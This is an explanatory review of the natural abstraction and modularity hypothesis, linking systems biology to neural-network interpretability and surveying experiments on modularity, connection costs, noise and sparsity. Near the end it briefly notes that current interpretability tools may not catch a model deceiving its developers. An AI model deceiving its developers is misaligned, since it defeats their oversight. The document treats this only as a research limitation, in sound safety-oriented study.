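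This can happen, but the argument also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can tell anyone who finds a mess to look for better units. A fair test needs a method for finding the right units. *The Plan − 2024 Update* reports that Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image-generating network, hoping for edits such as moving one person's head. It worked poorly, they learned little from the failure, and they now consider the project a major mistake. Alon's book gave Wentworth a precedent for finding order in evolved systems but few tools for finding it in networks. In a comment under the 2024 update, he calls the book probably the best example he knows of real theory in biology, but finds most of its specifics "too narrow for our purposes."

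### Did systems biology shape interpretability?

Wentworth also suspects that biology influenced interpretability research from the start. As he recalls, most people in 2014 and 2015 assumed that trained networks were inscrutable. Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, expected plenty of structure because he had seen some systems biology, and Wentworth wouldn't be surprised if Olah had read Alon's book.

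Olah's writing supports this only in part. Olah and colleagues write that when they began tracing the connections between units, "we expected to find something quite messy." Instead they found connections that they could read as algorithms, such as a car detector built from detectors for wheels and windows. The remark is about connections and describes what a team of six expected, so Olah may well have expected individual units to make sense years earlier. Still, it doesn't fit the idea that biology had taught the team to expect order. If anything, this makes their findings more persuasive, since people who expect a mess are less likely to imagine a pattern.

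Biology did shape how they described their work. *Zoom In* compares interpretability to early microscopy and models its three main claims on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, one of which proved badly wrong. *Zoom In* claims that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The third claim, which the team calls universality, is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

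Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]*, makes the link to Alon explicit by citing his work on motifs and identifying one of them, the toggle switch, in an image network. In cells, a toggle switch consists of two genes that activate themselves and repress each other. The network's circuit for dog heads facing different ways has a similar pattern, spread over successive layers because signals in the network only move forward. In another motif, found only in neural networks, detectors for the same shape at different angles use rotated copies of the same wiring. Recognizing this motif can simplify some circuits as much as fiftyfold.

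But the review's statistical argument doesn't carry over to neural networks. As Olah points out, the usual methods for finding motifs assume that most possible connections are absent. That is true of Alon's map of *E. coli*, where only about 0.3% of possible connections exist. In many neural networks, however, each unit has a weighted connection from every unit in the layer before it. Counting patterns of connections then reveals nothing, so researchers have to look at the sizes of the weights.

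Olah also compares polysemanticity to pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects, and universality to convergent evolution, in which separate species arrive at the same solution, as dolphins and bats did with echolocation. He notes that echolocation is a shared ability, whereas universality concerns internal parts, so the same mutation arising several times would be a closer match. He calls the analogies speculative and says he might not stand by them after more thought.

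Much of the theory was still missing as of Wentworth's 2025 update. Natural latents came from studying the physical world and asking which abstractions suit it. Wentworth and Lorell also want to know how patterns in the environment come to be represented inside a trained network, a question they call wide open. So six years after the review, the theory was least developed where it concerned neural networks. One commenter doubted that a single theory exists, comparing the search for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy.

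### Objections to the step

A reader of the 2023 plan gave another reason to expect simplicity, which is that living things have to control themselves. A human body has about 40 trillion cells, each with tens of millions of proteins. Nobody could move a hand if it meant managing a web in which everything affects everything else. A commenter under the original review had similarly argued that an AI that improves itself intelligently has to understand its own parts, and that people might be able to use its descriptions of them.

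Another reader replied that the things people want to control may not be the things the system controls. The human body probably regulated its weight well in the environment where it evolved, but that doesn't mean doctors know how to end obesity today. A tumor sustains itself well, but that doesn't make it easy to stop. Similarly, a network might have simple internal controls for writing good code but none for the honesty its developers want. The first reader answered that drugs such as semaglutide do seem to control weight by triggering the right cascade, and settled on the narrower claim that anything easy to control is simple at some level of description. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the behaviors people most need to control are easy to control.

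Structure also depends on history. Fish fins and dolphin flippers do similar jobs, but a fin consists of parallel rays moved by muscles inside the body, while a flipper is a modified foreleg with finger bones. The commenter who gave this example concluded that the pressure to have some structure for a job is much stronger than the pressure to have a particular one. If so, researchers may have to study each network from scratch. The best reply from biology is the search for adapting circuits, in which every robust design belonged to one of two families, but those circuits had only three parts.

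Training also depends on history, which partly supports Wentworth's argument. Suppose a solution requires 30 yes-or-no choices and does nothing until all of them are right. Blind search has about a billion combinations to try. If the choices fall into three groups of ten, and each group is useful by itself, the groups can be searched separately, which leaves only 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 combinations. A commenter on the 2025 update argued along these lines that training can find complicated solutions only when they come in small, useful pieces. He had not worked out the mathematics for real networks, and a piece that is easy to learn may still be hard for a person to understand.

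Another commenter questioned whether tidy diagrams are evidence about the world. Wentworth had asked why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes and arrows. The commenter answered that people can't keep track of many interacting causes, so they draw diagrams only where there are few. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C. Textbooks instead explain the simulation program that gives the answer, because the program is simple even though the molecules' behavior is not. Neural networks could be similar, with a short training program producing a result that has no short explanation. Someone else replied that a rougher question, such as why methanol doesn't freeze at −108°C, might have an understandable answer. Whether rough answers are enough depends on the purpose, and Wentworth's standard is that an approximation must not fail badly in unusual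 situations.

The last objection concerns Wentworth's plan to find a suitable concept inside an AI and make it the AI's goal. A critic of the 2025 update replied that values are spread messily through a whole mind, so replacing them precisely might be as hard as building a new mind. It is hard to imagine, for example, a small edit to a person's brain that would make them devote the rest of their life to one arbitrary project, however much they later changed. Another commenter pointed out that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, and do it nearly as well as for their own. This suggests that the machinery for planning is fairly separate from the goals it serves. After several hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about redirecting a mind toward well-defined research problems, but still doubted that the method would work for human values.

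## Do experiments on artificial networks bear the argument out?

Wentworth expected that systems shaped by a world made up of parts would develop matching parts. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on artificial networks since 2005. The results depend heavily on how they train the networks and count the parts.

### Measuring modularity

The usual measure is a score called Q. A program sorts a network's nodes into groups and compares the share of links inside the groups with the share expected if the links were rearranged at random. In a network with m links, let group c contain L_c internal links, and let its nodes have d_c link ends in total. Then

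Q = Σ [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²],

summed over the groups. Take two triangles joined by one link. There are 7 links and so 14 link ends, and each triangle has 3 internal links and 7 link ends, which gives

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36.

Putting all six nodes in one group gives a Q of 0. But the program looks for the division with the highest Q, so even a network with no real parts scores above zero. A plain ring of six nodes reaches 0.17 when cut into two arcs. A score therefore means little without scores from suitable control networks to compare it with.

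Q also measures only the wiring. If two strong connections always cancel each other, they transmit nothing, but Q still counts both. The result also depends on how researchers convert a neural network's weights into link strengths, and different conversions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Measuring shared information instead has another problem, because two parts that never communicate will still share a lot of information if both preserve the input.

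Modules are especially hard to identify in layered networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) explains that each input feeds many units and links run only between neighboring layers, so the standard method often cuts one working part into several pieces. The paper also distinguishes structural modularity, which Q measures, from functional modularity, which means that components do specialized and fairly independent jobs. A unit that responds only to cars but takes its inputs from all over the network would be specialized, and useful to anyone trying to understand the network, without belonging to a structural module.

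### Goals that keep changing

Alon's chapter on modularity is based on experiments that Kashtan and Alon published in 2005. In one, they evolved tiny neural networks to detect patterns on a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Each half of the retina might or might not contain one of several target patterns. When the goal was always to report whether both halves contained a target, the resulting networks were tangled. When the goal kept alternating between "left and right" and "left or right," the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only this final part had to change when the goal switched. A second experiment, with logic circuits, also produced modules. Even though the goal changed every 20 generations, the circuits reached a given level of performance faster than under a fixed goal.

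In 2022, a team mentored by Wentworth at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, tried to replicate Kashtan and Alon's result. The attempt mostly failed. The team varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents, and got tangled networks under both fixed and alternating goals. It had used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original and left out the logic circuits. Its members thought that an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon proposed shouldn't depend on such details, but they planned a closer copy to check.

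Their suggested explanation was that repeating the same switch between goals could select for a tangled network. A modular network can adapt to a new goal by changing only a few weights, but some tangled network may need even fewer changes for that particular switch. A better test would use many goals built from the same subtasks and never repeat one. The team hadn't yet tested this explanation, and it acknowledged that its program might have been unable to find modular solutions. The explanation also doesn't account for why Kashtan and Alon got modules from the same switch.

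It also wasn't clear what counts as a modular change of goal. The team proposed that a change is modular if a network that does well on the old goal and one that does well on the new goal could differ in just one submodule. A commenter pointed out that a network can often perform its task with about 10% of its weights. Replacing that 10% would turn a solution to one goal into a solution to any other, so every change would count as modular.

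Two other simulations suggest that the effect is real but depends on the setup. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, ran the alternating retina task with nearly the same kinds of mutation as Kashtan and Alon. The networks became highly modular when the goal changed quickly, but the effect was much weaker when it changed slowly. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added one. Multiplying keeps a near-zero connection close to zero, so unneeded links stay weak, whereas adding a random number keeps bringing them back.

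A reader of the team's work tried the idea on a neural network, using ordinary training instead of simulated evolution. The network took two handwritten digits, side by side, as input. One version was always trained to output their sum, x + y. The other was trained to output ax + by, where a and b were whole numbers that changed every 10 passes through the data, and then trained on the plain sum for a final 10 passes. The reader then swapped one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the changing one, about a fifth lower.

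This is weak evidence. There were only about four runs of each version, and some runs with changing goals failed to learn anything. The reader was also rightly unhappy with the measure. It depends only on distances between patterns of activity, and rotating the patterns leaves those distances the same, so a layer that keeps the two digits in separate units can get the same score as one that blends them across every unit.

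### A price on connections

Clune and colleagues were mainly testing a different explanation, that modules arise from pressure to limit connections. Nerve fibers take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. A network that keeps its connections few and short may form clusters even if its goal never changes.

They evolved networks on the fixed "left and right" task for 25,000 generations, in 50 runs with a connection cost and 50 without. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections.

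| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| One unit that solves the left half exactly and another that solves the right | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |

The third row matters most for interpretability. In those runs, a researcher could identify a single unit that indicates whether there is a target on the left. The networks with a connection cost also performed slightly better. A separate search found networks that performed perfectly at every level of modularity, which helps explain why selecting for performance alone doesn't produce modules, since non-modular networks can work just as well.

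A connection cost also raised Q on a task that had no separate parts, though by less, so a high Q is not enough to show that a network mirrors the structure of its task. In later simulations, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that connection costs also produced hierarchical networks, whose modules solve a problem by solving its subproblems. These networks adapted faster too.

Wentworth doubts that a penalty on connections is the main cause of modularity in biology, although he finds the idea plausible for the human brain. He argues that if organisms were under strong pressure to save on connections, connections should take up a large share of their resources, but in most organisms they don't. A bacterium's signaling machinery, for example, takes few resources to make because the bacterium needs few copies of each molecule. He also thinks the penalty would have to be delicately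 balanced, strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it removes useful connections, yet modularity is found in nearly every organism.

Clune and colleagues partly concede the first point. Their best evidence that evolution minimizes connections comes from blood vessels and nervous systems, and they call for more work on costs inside cells. Their simulations seem to answer the second, because the result held across a wide range of connection costs. But their algorithm treats performance and cost as separate objectives and can keep a network that does well on either. In natural selection, both affect a single quantity, the number of surviving offspring, so Wentworth's worry about balance may still apply to real organisms.

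### What ordinary training produces

Changing goals or a penalty on connections pushed all these networks toward modularity. Interpretability researchers mostly study networks made without either pressure. Some early work found that ordinarily trained networks were somewhat modular, and Wentworth relied on such findings in 2020. But according to the AI Safety Camp team, Daniel Filan, one of the researchers behind such a finding, reran the experiments with another measure and found no more modularity than expected by chance.

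Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue more broadly that ordinary training produces what they call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other. They compare it to spaghetti code, much as the biologist in Wentworth's opening story described evolution's products as a spaghetti tower. The opposite, a unified factored representation, handles each concept once and keeps independent things separate.

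Kumar and colleagues take their evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took in a pixel's position and gave back its color. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site made mutated offspring of the networks behind them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull, and the resulting picture looks identical to the original.

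The two networks are very different inside. Because the input is just a position, each unit's activity can be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchwork, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. The trained network might have been just as orderly when viewed in the right combinations of units, which is how Wentworth defends messy networks in general. The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues tried one alternative set of combinations, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

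The problem may be the fixed target rather than gradient-based training itself. In an earlier experiment that they cite, the evolutionary method behind Picbreeder produced more bloated networks when it aimed directly at a picture than when people had reached the same picture by choosing what they liked. This fits Kashtan and Alon's results. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a face, and later pictures inherited it.

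The comparison shows that networks with identical behavior can have very different internal representations, and that ordinary training doesn't always produce a well-organized one. It doesn't show how common disorganized representations are in large models. Kumar and colleagues examine only three pictures in detail, and each network learned just one, so its data didn't favor learning that skulls in general are symmetric. The researchers suggest training on two skulls, then four, then trillions, and leave open whether more examples would unify the representation.

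The evidence cited for language models comes from odd failures and existing studies. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that its mechanisms had merged or only that it had more of them. Studies of networks' internals provide better evidence. A network trained on the board game Othello tracked the board with a large collection of narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. Claude, Anthropic's language model, added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough estimate of the sum.

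These examples also show that a fractured network can still be understood. A rule about three neighboring squares on an Othello board is easy to understand, and researchers found it by examining the network. But there are so many such rules that a network like this could be readable piece by piece and still have no description short enough for one person to hold in mind.

Ordinary training can also reach an orderly solution if it continues long enough. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to do division modulo 97. They used weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights. The network learned its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but failed on new ones until about step 79,000. In between, regular patterns slowly sharpened inside it. However, this kind of arithmetic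 is unusually tidy compared with most of what a language model learns.

To make the network more orderly, they then trained a second network to compress its activity and penalized the first for activity that was hard to compress. In a comparison of typical runs, this cut the training needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12. The same penalty made the internals of a network trained to draw a butterfly much more regular.

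Order inside a network can have practical benefits. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built networks by hand to compute the absolute value of x, with a single weight setting the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly retrained these networks on positive numbers only, first toward a new slope and then back. The hand-built networks kept the correct shape for negative numbers much better than ordinarily trained ones, provided the new slope wasn't too far from the old one. Bred picture networks had a similar advantage. Lehman and Stanley also worked on the skull and butterfly studies, so this line of evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers.

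Lehman and Stanley also point out that several tidy representations usually fit the same data. For example, the absolute value function is identical to one period of a triangle wave between −1 and 1, and a network could be orderly using either one. This is awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it means that even well-organized minds may not settle on the same concepts.

### Adding noise or removing connections

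Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested the effect of noise, the main pressure in Wentworth's argument about cells. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output depended on just one input. With no noise, the network mixed all four signals and separated them at the end. Noise of constant size made no difference. But when the noise in each unit grew with the unit's activity, as it does in real nerve cells, the network divided into four separate channels.

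The mathematics explains why the type of noise matters. If unit j has activity h_j and connects to output i with weight W_ij, the noise adds an average error of

σ² Σ W_ij² |h_j|^α,

where σ sets the overall strength of the noise and α sets how fast it grows with activity. With constant noise, α is 0 and only the squared weights remain. That is the same penalty as weight decay, and rotating the signals so that they mix doesn't change it, so the network has no reason to keep them apart. When α is above 0, each weight's penalty also depends on how active its unit is, and mixing can become expensive.

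This is the closest that experiments on artificial networks come to the review's argument about robustness, but it has limits. Stronger noise made the network more modular but also less accurate. The number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task. A network without nonlinear units stayed mixed even with the right kind of noise.

Penalizing connections works in modern training too. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network on five related calculations, such as a + b and ab. They penalized the absolute size of each weight, which drives many weights to zero. They then removed weights one at a time to see which calculations suffered. When they kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation, the network could still do that calculation but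 got worse at the others. On their 0-to-1 scale of specialization, the deepest block of weights scored 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first block stayed mostly shared, so the network developed specialized parts but not fully separate modules. A penalty on squared weights worked much less well, as one would expect from Qian's formula.

Soligo and colleagues penalized long connections in networks trained to move around small grids. The networks developed separate modules for moving along each axis, but performed moderately worse. The researchers confirmed what each module did by altering its weights and watching the behavior change.

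Researchers at OpenAI applied the idea to language in 2025 by training transformers in which most weights had to be zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they isolated small circuits whose parts matched recognizable concepts. Making the networks sparser made them easier to understand but less capable. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Leading language models have far more weights than that, and their developers don't train them this way.

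### What researchers can explain in large models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the state of the field as of November 2026 for networks trained in the normal way. Researchers have worked out how small transformers do modular arithmetic, and have identified circuits in language models that continue a repeated sequence or pick the right name to finish a sentence. Since mid-2024 they have also used sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of weights. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to describe a model's activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a very long list, and many of these features make sense to people.

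This is a real achievement for anyone who expected to find only noise. But the survey's overall assessment of neural networks is that "we do not understand how they work or reliably control what they do." Models can reason in ways that researchers can't yet trace, and existing explanations are incomplete and hard to scale up. Barez and colleagues also say it is unclear whether current methods can catch the failures that matter most for safety, such as a model deceiving its developers.

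One weakness they list bears directly on Wentworth's hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features when researchers train them again from a different random start, so some of the features may come from the tool rather than the model. Researchers would have to rule this out before using such features to show that different minds converge on the same concepts.
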